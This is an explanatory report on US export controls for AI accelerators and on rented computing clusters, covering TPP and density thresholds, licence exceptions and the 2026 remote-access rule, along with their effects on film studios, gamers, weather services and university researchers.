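# Limits on access to AI chips and computing clusters, and their effects on legitimate users

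## What do hardware access rules restrict, and who else uses the hardware?

Hardware access rules are government limits on who may buy, rent or operate the powerful chips used for artificial intelligence (AI). The best known are the export controls that the United States introduced in October 2022 and has revised several times, most recently in November 2026. They are mainly meant to keep certain countries and companies, especially in China, from building and running the most advanced AI models. But film studios, video game players, weather services, chemists, university laboratories and small companies use the same chips or closely related ones, so the rules can affect them even though they are not the intended targets.

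### Accelerators and clusters

An accelerator is a chip that does many simple calculations at once. Most accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs), which engineers first designed to draw pictures on a screen. A computer's central processor (CPU) has relatively few powerful cores that work quickly through varied instructions, while a GPU has thousands of weaker cores that apply the same instruction to different numbers. This suits graphics because a GPU can work out each pixel's colour mostly independently of the others. A game that redraws a screen of about 8.3 million pixels (3,840 by 2,160) sixty times a second must work out nearly 500 million pixel colours every second.

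AI models and scientific simulations can both be divided into many small calculations that a chip can do separately. A neural network, the type of program behind most current AI, consists largely of multiplications of big tables of numbers, and each entry in the result can be computed separately. Training, which creates or changes a model, repeats those multiplications over huge amounts of data and adjusts the network after each round. Inference, which runs a finished model, needs far less arithmetic per use. A weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and updates each from its neighbours, and a molecular simulation calculates the forces on each atom from the atoms nearby. Many simulations need more digits of precision than AI does, and chipmakers have added circuits that mainly speed up AI, but the calculations are similar enough that one product can serve all these uses.

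A cluster is a set of accelerators networked so that they can work on one task. Clusters are often built from servers with eight accelerators each, and the largest AI clusters join thousands of these servers. The links between chips, called the interconnect, matter a great deal for training a large model, because the chips must exchange results at every step and slow links leave them idle. They matter much less for rendering a film, where each machine can draw its own frame independently. Weather models fall in between, because neighbouring regions of the map must exchange data along their edges.

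### Why governments regulate the hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard case for governing AI through its chips. Developers need data, algorithms and computing power. Once someone has published data or algorithms, anyone can copy them at almost no cost. Chips are physical objects, and Sastry, Heim and colleagues argue that four properties make them easier to govern.

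Large installations of AI chips are detectable, partly because they use so much power. Amazon's cloud division announced a machine with 20,000 H100s, then Nvidia's leading AI chip. By one estimate, the machine would draw more than 25 megawatts before cooling. Chip owners can also cut off a user's access, and two people cannot use the same chip time at once. Regulators can count the chips and compare them by speed, memory and interconnect. Very few firms make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC fabricates most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia held over 90% of the market for data-centre GPUs.

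On this account, a well-targeted rule should also not affect most people. Sastry and colleagues estimated that AI chips for data centres made up less than 1% of all high-end chips produced in 2022, and roughly one in 400,000 chips of any kind. The estimate predates much of the growth in AI data centres and does not include how many of those chips were used for something other than AI.

Sastry and colleagues also list weaknesses of governing AI through hardware. Better algorithms let developers reach a given level of ability with less computing power each year, and progress in splitting a training run across several sites would make large runs harder to spot. Some worrying capabilities need little hardware. With $200 and one GPU, researchers removed the safety training from Llama 2 Chat, a model whose files Meta had made public. A government that wanted to prevent this through hardware would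 have to control machines that hobbyists own. Sastry and colleagues instead recommend that rules exclude small-scale AI computing and all non-AI computing. They also warn that the boundary may blur, since it may be possible to train a model by linking many gaming GPUs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) adds that the approach may not work for long, because chip manufacturing may not stay so concentrated.

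### Four kinds of rule

The most familiar rules limit chip purchases. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, requires a licence to send chips above certain performance levels to listed countries. It mainly measures performance by total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. On November 19, 2026, BIS added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand to the list because it sees a risk of diversion, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt, but a Brazilian university's order for covered chips may now depend on a licence.

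A company that cannot import a chip may still be able to rent time on one abroad, and a second kind of rule limits this. The November 2026 rule covers chips for data centres that provide more than 12 million TPP, equivalent to about 758 H100s, to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into such a data centre. BIS (2026) said the aim was to prevent customers from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. The customer loses access, although the licensing duty falls on suppliers and data-centre operators.

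Governments can also require owners to report large clusters without forbidding anything. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, applied this requirement to clusters in a single data centre that had links faster than 100 gigabits per second and could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. Owners had to disclose each cluster's location and computing power. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari takes the order as evidence that such reporting is administratively workable, though nobody tested how accurate the reports would be if a firm wanted to hide something.

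The remaining kind is a control built into the chip. One proposal would have an accelerator count its operations and halt at a licensed maximum. Another would put a second processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the main chip. H100s already contain counters for operations, data traffic and power draw, but their designers meant them for debugging, and an owner can access them through the chip's control software. Ansari lists tamper-resistant metering as a topic for further research and cites an estimate that development would take 18 months to four years, with another four years before enough chips included it. Every copy of the chip would have the device, so the limit would also apply to a chemistry laboratory that bought one.

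AI laws also set thresholds that apply to models rather than machines. Under the European Union's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic on decimal numbers, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP and counts later fine-tuning, according to the copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on the most powerful models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think-tank report. These thresholds count all the computation used to train one model, whereas a hardware limit usually concerns how much a machine can do each second (FLOP/s). Four H100s running at 30% of their peak 16-bit speed would need roughly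 270 years to reach 10^25 FLOP, and a render farm of any size will never reach it if it trains no models. When New York's law takes effect in January 2027, it will not apply to academic AI research at the state's accredited colleges and universities, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1426* (2026).

### The other users

Film and 3D artists use accelerators to turn models of scenes into finished images. A 90-minute film at 24 frames a second has 129,600 frames. If each frame took one machine an hour, a farm of 100 machines would need 54 days. A freelance artist typically works on a single workstation with one or two GPUs, while a large studio or rendering service may run thousands of machines, many of them with CPUs only. Gamers are the largest group and have the smallest machines, either a home computer with one graphics card or a console. Some stream games from a data centre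 instead, so they depend on the operator's access to chips.

Weather and climate modelling can require large machines. The Swiss weather service, MeteoSwiss, moved its operational forecasts to GPUs in 2016, on a machine with about a hundred accelerator cards, and the big global forecasting and climate centres use supercomputers with thousands of processors. Molecular simulation usually needs less hardware. A typical job simulates a protein in water, perhaps 100,000 atoms, for days on one GPU, and a research group may run dozens of copies from different starting positions. The copies need no fast links between them, so the Folding@home project could spread such work over volunteers' home computers. Much academic simulation runs only on CPUs, which limits on accelerators do not cover. *An Empirical Analysis of High-Performance Computing Education in Germany* (2026) identified 87 clusters at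 German universities and colleges and sorted them by their number of CPU cores.

Hardware use by university AI researchers is better documented. In a 2024 survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), a typical academic respondent could use about four GPUs at a time, and 85% had no budget for cloud computing. A typical job is to train or adapt a small language model for a conference paper. Among language-processing papers that gave their hardware, *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026) found that setups of 3 to 16 GPUs had become more common, while papers with more than 32 remained rare. These counts are probably too low. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (2025) compared 140 papers with their first authors' own accounts and found that 46.4% of the authors had used more GPUs than the paper stated, while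 15% had used fewer. Many researchers share machines with other departments. Australian institutions had on average 355 GPUs per 1,000 active users, or about one for every three people, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). AI took up most of the GPU time at most of these institutions, but some had bought GPUs specifically for visualisation.

A small firm might rent one eight-GPU server for a week to adapt a freely available model to its own documents. This would cost about $7,500 at the price Sastry and colleagues used in early 2024, roughly $5.60 an hour for an H100 on a three-year commitment. They estimate that a 10^26-operation training run costs at least $100 million, though their assumptions about price and chip speed imply a figure closer to $520 million. A rule based on total computing scale can therefore leave nearly all of the hardware's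 other users unaffected, with supercomputing centres and the largest studios as the likely exceptions. But if the rule applies to individual chips, an artist who wants one very fast card is as exposed to it as a company that wants ten thousand. The October 2023 revision of the US controls, for example, covered a gaming card, Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090.

### Who counts as a legitimate user

A legitimate user is a person or organisation that uses the hardware for something the rule is not meant to prevent, whether or not it involves AI. Examples include a doctoral student who trains a small language model and a studio that renders cartoons. BIS similarly speaks of promoting American technology for "legitimate commercial purposes", but its announcement does not define the phrase.

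Which companies the US controls are meant to restrict depends on how one interprets their aim. Morrison Foerster describes the controls as an effort to limit Chinese companies' access to the computing power for frontier AI, for both military and civilian purposes. On that reading, a Chinese firm that builds a consumer chatbot is a target even if no army uses its product. A Chinese animation studio that wants the same chips is not an intended target, but a rule based on where a company has its headquarters treats it the same way as the chatbot firm.

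Work with both civilian and military uses is harder to classify. Forecasts of wind and waves help fishing fleets and navies. Engineers use the same methods to model the airflow around a turbine blade and around a missile, and a chemist's simulation of how a drug binds to a protein can also show how a poison does. An official may deny a laboratory access because of what its work could be used for, even though its own scientists regard the laboratory as plainly legitimate because of what they intend to do. They may agree on every fact about the machine and the program but disagree about how much weight to give to a use that has not happened and that the laboratory may not control.

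## Which chips need an export licence, and how is the line drawn?

Whether a chip needs a US export licence depends mostly on figures on its manufacturer's data sheet. BIS sets the limits in entry 3A090 of the Commerce Control List, its catalogue of goods that may need a licence. An exporter compares the chip's figures with those limits, then checks the destination and the country where the buyer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. BIS has rewritten the entry several times since 2022, changing whether some gaming and graphics hardware needs a licence.

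### The 2022 limit on speed and links

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a licence to export a chip to China only if the chip met two conditions. It had to be able to exchange at least 600 gigabytes of data per second with chips other than memory. Its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length (the number of binary digits in each number it processed), also had to be at least 4,800. A chip working with 16-bit numbers reached that threshold at 300 trillion operations per second. BIS reviewed most applications under a presumption of denial, so an exporter could expect a refusal.

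These figures are equal to or just below those of Nvidia's A100, its main AI chip from 2020, which has 600 GB/s links and performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of 4,992. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card, released the same month, scored above 4,800 but did not meet the test because it exchanges data through a standard computer slot at about 64 GB/s. That speed is enough for gaming and rendering but far too low for large-scale training.

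However, the interconnect condition was easy to get round. Nvidia began to sell Chinese customers two new chips, the A800 and H800. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) describes these as basically the A100 and H100 with slower links and, on the H800, weaker 64-bit arithmetic. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek reportedly relied on a few thousand H800s and adapted its software to the slower links. The H800 was less suitable for scientists, because many simulations need 64-bit numbers. It kept the H100's full speed at AI arithmetic but performed only about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, against 34 trillion on the H100's ordinary 64-bit units. Neither condition in 3A090 required this cut in 64-bit speed.

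The 2022 score was also ambiguous. BIS told exporters to use the longest bit length of any input or output. AI chips commonly multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the products in 32 bits, so a literal reading could double a chip's score.

### Total processing performance

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) dropped the interconnect condition. BIS explained that it had learned of other chips with "nearly comparable" ability to train AI models. It also accepted complaints that exporters could calculate the old score in several ways, and replaced it with TPP, for which it gave an exact formula:

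TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak number of multiply-accumulate steps per second, in trillions. In each step, the chip multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a third. Each step counts as two operations on data sheets, which is why the formula contains a 2. An exporter can multiply the data sheet's figure for trillions of operations per second by the bit length, which is now the length of the longest number being multiplied. If a chip works at several precisions, its highest score counts.

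Exporters must calculate TPP from a chip's speed at dense arithmetic. Nvidia's headline figures often assume sparsity, a shortcut that doubles the stated speed by skipping zeros in the data. The H100's data sheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second with sparsity, or about 989 trillion without it. Multiplying 989 by the bit length, 16, gives a TPP of about 15,824, more than three times the 4,800 threshold. The 8-bit speed gives almost the same TPP, because it is twice as high but the numbers are half as long.

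The RTX 4090 performs about 660.6 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying that figure by 8 gives a score of about 5,285, which is 10% over the line. After BIS removed the interconnect condition, exporting the card to China required a licence or an exception. Nvidia responded with the RTX 4090 D, a version for the Chinese market with the same top clock speed but 14,592 general-purpose cores instead of 16,384. It performs about 588 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a score of about 4,707, which is 2% below the line. Nvidia switched off whole blocks of the chip, so buyers lost some graphics capacity along with the AI capacity that BIS wanted to limit.

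### Performance density

If the rule limited only TPP, Nvidia could get around it by cutting the H100 into four equal chips. Each would score about 3,956, below the 4,800 threshold, and a buyer could order four times as many. BIS therefore added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. Each quarter of the H100 would have the same density as the whole chip, about 19.4.

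When measuring a chip's area, BIS counts only logic dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculating) made with non-planar transistors. These transistors have a raised structure and have been standard in advanced chips since the mid-2010s. A manufacturer therefore cannot lower the chip's performance density by adding cheap, older silicon to the package.

The 2023 rule combined the two measures into four thresholds, and Del Sozzo and colleagues list the same four under the January 2025 revision.

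| Line in entry 3A090 | TPP | Performance density | Chips neither designed nor marketed for data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| a.1 | 4,800 or more | Any | Covered |
| a.2 | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more | Exempt if TPP is below 4,800 |
| b.1 | 2,400 to below 4,800 | 1.6 to below 5.92 | Exempt |
| b.2 | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to below 5.92 | Exempt if TPP is below 4,800 |

BIS considers chips on the "a" lines the greatest concern. It described those on the "b" lines as less powerful but still usable for large-scale training by a developer with enough money. Another line, 3A090.c, covers high-bandwidth memory chips with more than 2 GB/s of bandwidth per square millimetre, unless they share a package with a processor.

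Because the lines depend partly on density, a video company could face tighter controls on its Nvidia L4s than an AI developer faced on more powerful H20s. The L4 is a 72-watt server card for processing video, rendering graphics and running finished AI models. It performs about 242 trillion 8-bit operations per second, for a TPP of about 1,940, but its die is only about 295 square millimetres. The resulting density of 6.6 puts it on line a.2, in the same tier as the H100. The H20, which Nvidia made for China, has a data-sheet speed of 148 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a TPP of 2,368. MUFG's *AI Chart Weekly* (2025) rounds this to 2.4k, which would put the chip exactly on the 2,400 line. The H20's die is about 814 square millimetres, much of it inactive, so its density is only 2.9. With that density and a TPP just under 2,400, it fell outside every line.

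Neither TPP nor density measures how fast a chip can read its memory, which matters a great deal for inference. A language model with 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, takes up about 70 gigabytes at 8 bits each. The chip must read all the parameters to write each word fragment for a single user. An H20 reads 4,000 GB/s, so it could do this at most 57 times a second. An H200, a later version of the H100 with faster memory, has almost seven times the H20's TPP but reads 4,800 GB/s, so it could do this at most 68 times a second. In April 2025 the US government addressed this gap by telling Nvidia in a letter that the H20 would need a licence, as would any chip that matched its memory or interconnect bandwidth. It later allowed H20 sales to resume.

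Some advanced logic chips are presumed to fall under the "a" lines because of a note that the Bureau of Industry and Security (2025) added. Morrison Foerster explains that factories and packaging companies must apply this presumption when they handle chips from designers without "approved" or "authorized" status. The November 2026 rule narrowed the ways to overcome it. A small company that designs a chip for cameras or network equipment may therefore have to prove that the chip is not an AI accelerator.

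### The arithmetic that scientists use

On most current accelerators, the highest score comes from AI arithmetic at 4, 8 or 16 bits. Simulations often need 64 bits because small rounding errors can build up over millions of steps. The H100 performs at most 67 trillion 64-bit operations per second. If it were scored only on those operations, its TPP would be 4,288, about 27% of its official score, and its density would be 5.3. It would still be on the list, but under the "b" lines.

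Even 4,288 overstates the H100's performance for many simulation programs, because it is based on matrix units that they do not use. The ordinary 64-bit units, at 34 trillion operations per second, would score 2,176, with a density of 2.7, which would put the H100 below every line. A climate scientist whose program uses only the ordinary units needs a licence because of circuits the program does not use.

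The mismatch is even greater for gaming cards. Games and rendering programs mainly use 32-bit arithmetic, although they also use the AI units to sharpen images and remove noise. The RTX 4090 would score about 2,643 on its ordinary 32-bit units and about 83 at 64 bits.

AI performance is also growing faster than scientific performance. Del Sozzo and colleagues examined Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from the mid-2000s to 2025 and found that 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years, while 64-bit speed doubled every 2.05 to 3.79 years, depending on which chips they counted. The two kinds of circuit share limited space on the die, and Nvidia removed most of the 64-bit units from the B300, its top chip of 2025, to make room for AI. The B300 has a TPP of about 56,000 but performs only about 1.25 trillion 64-bit operations per second. The V100, from 2017, performs 7.8 trillion and meets none of the licensing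 thresholds.

The B300 also shows why BIS uses a chip's highest score. If BIS counted only 64-bit arithmetic, the B300 would score 80 and need no licence, even though it is one of the strongest AI chips in the world. An exporter cannot reliably know which circuits a buyer will use, so it is more cautious to base the score on the most dangerous use.

In its 2022 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote that China was using advanced computing to design and test nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, so the restriction on physicists was partly intentional. But total processing performance (TPP) is a poor measure of that danger. The B300's TPP is more than three times the H100's, even though the B300 is weak at the 64-bit arithmetic used in weapons simulation. An older entry for whole computers uses "adjusted peak performance", which is based on 64-bit arithmetic. Under that entry,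 a computer exported to most countries needs no licence if it scores no more than 70 weighted trillion operations per second.

### Designed or marketed for data centres

Without an exemption, the density lines would have covered many ordinary gaming cards, which combine fast AI units with a fairly small die. The RTX 4070 Ti, for example, has a TPP of about 2,565 and a density of 8.7. The Bureau of Industry and Security therefore exempted chips that are "not designed or marketed for use in datacenters" and have a TPP below 4,800. It wanted to keep the lines from covering more and more consumer chips as the chips improved. The exemption still applies after a manufacturer builds the chip into a computer, so putting an exempt card in a gaming PC does not mean the PC needs a licence.

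The natural reading is that a chip must pass on both design and marketing, so a manufacturer's advertising alone can bring it under the rule. The entry itself defines neither "designed" nor "marketed", which leaves some doubt about professional workstation cards. Designers and engineers use these cards in desktop computers, but dealers may also offer them in rack-mounted servers.

The L4 and the RTX 4070 Ti use the same die design. The RTX 4070 Ti, a gaming card, has higher TPP and density but is exempt, while the L4 is in the strictest tier because Nvidia sells it for servers. The exemption works well for someone who needs one card in a desktop computer, but it doesn't help a rendering service or a university that wants low-power cards for a server room, even if neither trains any AI.

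The test also doesn't depend on what buyers do with the cards. Sastry and colleagues' worry about linked gaming GPUs applies here, because someone could fill a warehouse with exempt gaming cards, and the lack of fast links would make large-scale training slow but not impossible. Nvidia's licence for its GeForce driver software has forbidden most data-centre use since 2017, but a private contract is hard to enforce against a buyer who wants to hide the cards.

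The exemption does not cover products with a TPP of 4,800 or more, even those clearly meant for games. The RTX 4090 D has a density of about 7.7, well above the 5.92 threshold, and is exempt only because it is a consumer card with a TPP of 4,707. A server card with identical specifications would fall under line a.2.

### Exceptions for powerful consumer chips

A consumer chip above 4,800 may still qualify for a licence exception, a standing permission to export without an individual licence. In 2023 BIS created one, Notified Advanced Computing (NAC), for these chips and for data-centre chips on the "b" lines. Data-centre chips on the "a" lines, such as the H100 or the small L4, could not use NAC. The trade-law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) described the result as a notification requirement for "a small number of high-end gaming chips".

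An exporter sending RTX 4090s to China under the NAC licence exception needed a written purchase order and had to notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies had 25 calendar days to review the notification. If none objected, the exporter received a confirmation number for the customs filing; otherwise it could not use the exception. The procedure was closer to a quick licence application than a simple notice. A single notification could cover all shipments under one order, which favoured distributors over a studio that wanted two cards. NAC did not allow exports for military uses or to military users anywhere.

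Exports to listed countries without a US arms embargo, such as Saudi Arabia, needed no notification. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024) moved these exports into a separate exception, Advanced Computing Authorized (ACA), which also covers transfers inside China. Neither exception is open to countries under broader US sanctions, such as Iran, Russia and Cuba. BIS also made chips and computers in a lower tier, below the 3A090 lines, eligible for an older exception for consumer communication devices.

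The exceptions have since become harder to follow. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide for chips on the "a" lines. The rule also revised the NAC and ACA exceptions and added three more, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule's new requirements, but the text was still in the regulations eight months later (Baker McKenzie, 2026). Exporters were unsure what remained in force. In May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country still needed licences for these chips wherever they operated, unless an exception applied.

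A small dealer without a large chipmaker's lawyers may find it simpler to refuse an order than to work through the rules. One company or association warned the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) of this after the 2022 rule, writing that small and medium-sized firms might "over-comply" and block legitimate trade. BIS rejected the claim that only a handful of experts could understand the controls, but it did simplify the calculation.

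### The January 2026 lines for China

The most recent chip-level thresholds determine how the Bureau of Industry and Security reviews a licence application, not whether a chip needs a licence. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for some exports to China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000 and its total DRAM bandwidth, the speed at which it exchanges data with its main memory, is below 6,500 GB/s.

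BIS names two chips that fall within the limits, Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X. The H200 has the same TPP as the H100, about 15,800, and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X is close to both limits, with a TPP of about 20,900 and a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s. The B300 exceeds both limits.

The bandwidth figure covers memory inside the chip's package and memory mounted separately on the board. If the chip reaches some memory through its interconnect, the exporter may leave out that traffic only if it has already counted it as interconnect bandwidth. Exporters must also declare interconnect bandwidth, which was central to the 2022 test, but BIS did not set a limit for it.

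The memory threshold is closer than TPP to what some scientists need. Weather and fluid-flow programs often spend more time waiting for data from memory than calculating, so fast memory helps them as much as it helps a chatbot. The threshold therefore closes a gap in the AI controls but does not separate AI from simulation.

The change could greatly increase the computing power available in China. Del Sozzo and colleagues calculated that the B300 had 23.6 times the TPP of the H20, then the best chip Nvidia could export there, but only 3.54 times that of the H200. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, argued that controlled sales of the H200 would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem" (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026).

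To get approval, the exporter must show that the sales will not delay US orders, and an independent US laboratory must test samples from each shipment. Shipments of a product to China, measured in TPP, may not exceed half of what the manufacturer has shipped to US customers. A version made only for China, like the RTX 4090 D, could not qualify because it would have no US sales. The same limit rules out a version with weak AI units and strong 64-bit arithmetic made only for Chinese laboratories.

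The rule covers less powerful chips as well as the H200, so a Chinese university that wants a single L4 for video research can now ask for case-by-case review. But the exporter must submit the same certifications whatever the size of the order, including details of the customer's security and remote users. The chip must also ship from the United States, and Baker McKenzie notes that chips such as the H200 incur a 25% tariff when they pass through the country. If the university orders from a distributor in Singapore, the presumption of denial still applies. The presumption also applies if a Chinese animation company wants the chips for a studio abroad, although the company could seek case-by-case review for its studio in Shanghai.

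## When does a cluster, or rented time on one, cross a limit?

The limits in entry 3A090 apply to individual chips and where exporters send them. Until November 19, 2026, they did little to stop a Chinese company from renting the same chips in Malaysia or Japan. A rule that took effect that day requires a licence once the rented chips together exceed a set amount of computing power. Other limits on whole clusters have lapsed, never took effect or are only proposals. Their thresholds range from 16 H100s to about 100,000.

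### Why renting was outside the rules

In January 2009 BIS published an advisory opinion concluding that export controls did not apply to computing capacity provided through a grid or cloud. It reaffirmed that view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). BIS understood an export to mean hardware or software leaving the country, and a customer who sends a job to a distant machine and gets back the results receives neither. Similarly, BIS held that foreigners could remotely use programs on American servers without an export taking place, as long as they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

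A film studio in Shanghai could therefore render on a thousand H100s in Tokyo without anyone needing a US licence for the rental, and a Shanghai laboratory could train a language model on the same machines.

The new rule applies the licence requirement to the chips themselves, when someone exports them from the United States, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country. It does not redefine renting as an export, but whether any of these actions needs a licence now depends partly on who will use the chips remotely. US regulations define a transfer within a country as a change in an item's end use or end user, so a transfer can happen without the chip moving. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that BIS has narrowed its old position considerably but not entirely abandoned it.

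The new test doesn't seem to cover chips that stay in the United States, since nobody exports, re-exports or transfers them abroad. BIS said it was targeting remote computing arrangements that involve data centres in third countries. If that reading is right, the Shanghai studio could still rent a thousand H100s in Virginia, provided no other restriction applied to it.

The legal status of past rentals is less settled. In the new rule, BIS also comments on the status of earlier data-centre projects that served Chinese companies remotely, and Morrison Foerster calls these assertions "significant but contestable".

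### What triggers a licence

The new test is in section 744.24 of the export regulations, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The text uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI" because an executive order changed the government's terminology. BIS aims to keep certain foreign companies from renting enough computing power to train or run advanced models, so the test covers both training and inference.

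An exporter first checks whether the hardware is covered. The test applies to chips listed under 3A090, except separately sold high-bandwidth memory, and to computers and other products containing those chips, along with the associated software and technology. The RTX 4090 is covered because its TPP exceeds 4,800. The RTX 4070 Ti is not covered, so a data centre full of them would seem to need no licence under this test, whoever rented them.

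A server built abroad around a covered US-origin chip counts the same way as one built in the United States. US export rules normally ignore a small share of American content in a foreign-made product, but Morrison Foerster explain that this allowance does not apply here.

The exporter then checks whether the data centre will serve customers that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, counts more than 20 embargoed countries, including China, Cuba, Iran and North Korea. An animation studio in Paris with a Chinese parent company therefore counts as a Chinese customer, while the Shanghai office of a French studio does not. The data centre itself can be anywhere abroad. The test also covers indirect access, so a customer cannot avoid it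 by renting through a reseller.

The third element is quantity. A licence is necessary only if the data centre will provide such customers with more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, which is the sum of the chips' individual scores. One H100 has a TPP of 15,824:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758.3

A data centre could thus provide 758 H100s without crossing the limit, but 759 would exceed it. Fewer of the newer chips are needed to cross it. At about 56,000 TPP each, 215 B300s would do so, as would three of Nvidia's racks of 72. A rendering service that used RTX 4090s, at 5,285 TPP each, would need 2,271 of them to cross the limit.

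These quantities are far more than most studios or laboratories rent, and they are enough for serious AI work. DeepSeek trained its V3 model in about two months on 2,048 H800s, which do AI arithmetic as fast as H100s. Their combined TPP was 32.4 million, or 2.7 times the limit. A developer that stayed within the limit by using 758 H100s could still complete the same run in about five months, if the chips worked equally efficiently.

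TPP measures speed, so the limit does not obviously depend on how long a customer keeps the chips. A studio that rents 800 H100s for one weekend to finish a film exceeds 12,000,000 TPP, while an AI company that rents 700 for a year does not, even though it gets more than 150 times as much computation. Rendering is especially likely to come in short bursts before a deadline, so a limit on total chip-hours would suit it better than a limit on speed.

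### Linked sites and shared customers

Chips in separate buildings can count towards the same limit. The 12,000,000 TPP can be at one data centre or spread across "linked data centres", which Morrison Foerster describe as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a cloud company provided Chinese customers with 400 H100s in Singapore and 400 in Malaysia, and ran the two sites as one service, the total would be about 12.7 million TPP.

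This makes sense for a service that can move a customer's work between sites. But rendering is much easier to split between sites than training, because each site can draw different frames and send back only the finished images. So two sites may count as linked even if their connection is too slow to train a large model efficiently. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider keeping the computing that serves customers from the restricted countries separate.

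It is also unclear whether several small customers are counted separately or together. Suppose ten unrelated Chinese animation studios each rent 80 H100s from one data centre. Each studio uses about 1.27 million TPP, but together they use 12.7 million. Morrison Foerster describe the limit as applying to what a data centre provides to "companies", which suggests adding their use together. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* refers to computing power supplied to "an entity", which suggests counting each one separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security uses the plural in its summary and the singular in its background section.

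If customers share the total, a small studio could lose its supplier because of what other customers rent. An operator close to the limit would have a reason to turn away new Chinese customers, and a company that wanted 20 GPUs for a cartoon would be easier to refuse than one that wanted 500 for a chatbot. Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the aggregation method as subjects companies should consider commenting on to BIS.

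### Knowledge and later changes

An exporter needs a licence only if it has "knowledge", at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go to such a use. In US export law, "knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and officials can infer that awareness if a company deliberately avoids finding out. A distributor that sells 1,000 H100s to a new data centre therefore cannot protect itself by never asking who the customers are. BIS expects "robust due diligence" on customers and on who owns or controls them.

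The test can also apply after a lawful sale. Suppose a Japanese company buys 2,000 H100s to serve Japanese universities, then loses a contract and offers half of them to a Chinese games developer. The original exporter needed no licence, because nobody planned this when it shipped the chips. But the change would give a Chinese company about 15.8 million TPP, so whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, must now get a licence, even if they had no role in the original purchase.

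An operator that was already providing more than the limit before the rule must obtain a licence within 90 days of November 19, 2026, which is by February 17, 2027, to continue. Otherwise, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) wrote, it may face future export restrictions, which could cut off its supply of new chips. The text requires the operator to have the licence by then, so applying in time may not be enough if BIS is slow to decide. A separate provision protects some shipments already in transit for 30 days.

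BIS will review applications case by case, with no presumption of denial, so a studio or laboratory with harmless work has a real chance of approval. But the supplier faces paperwork and an uncertain wait, and has less reason than the customer to put up with them because it can usually rent the same chips to someone else.

BIS issued the 132-page rule without first asking for comments. Johnson notes that it could do this under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 by using an "interim final rule". Companies and researchers can send comments until January 19, 2027, two months after the rule took effect and about a month before the deadline for existing services.

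### The exclusion for recommender systems

The licence requirement does not apply to "commercial recommender systems", the programs that choose which products an online shop displays or which posts appear in a social media feed. Many are large neural networks that run on the same accelerators as chatbots. The Bureau of Industry and Security excluded them because it judged that they "do not pose the same national security threat".

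Under the exclusion, BIS treats identical hardware differently depending on its use. A Chinese retailer can rent more than 758 H100s abroad to recommend shoes, but the operator will presumably need some way to establish that the chips do nothing else, because they could switch to training a language model within hours.

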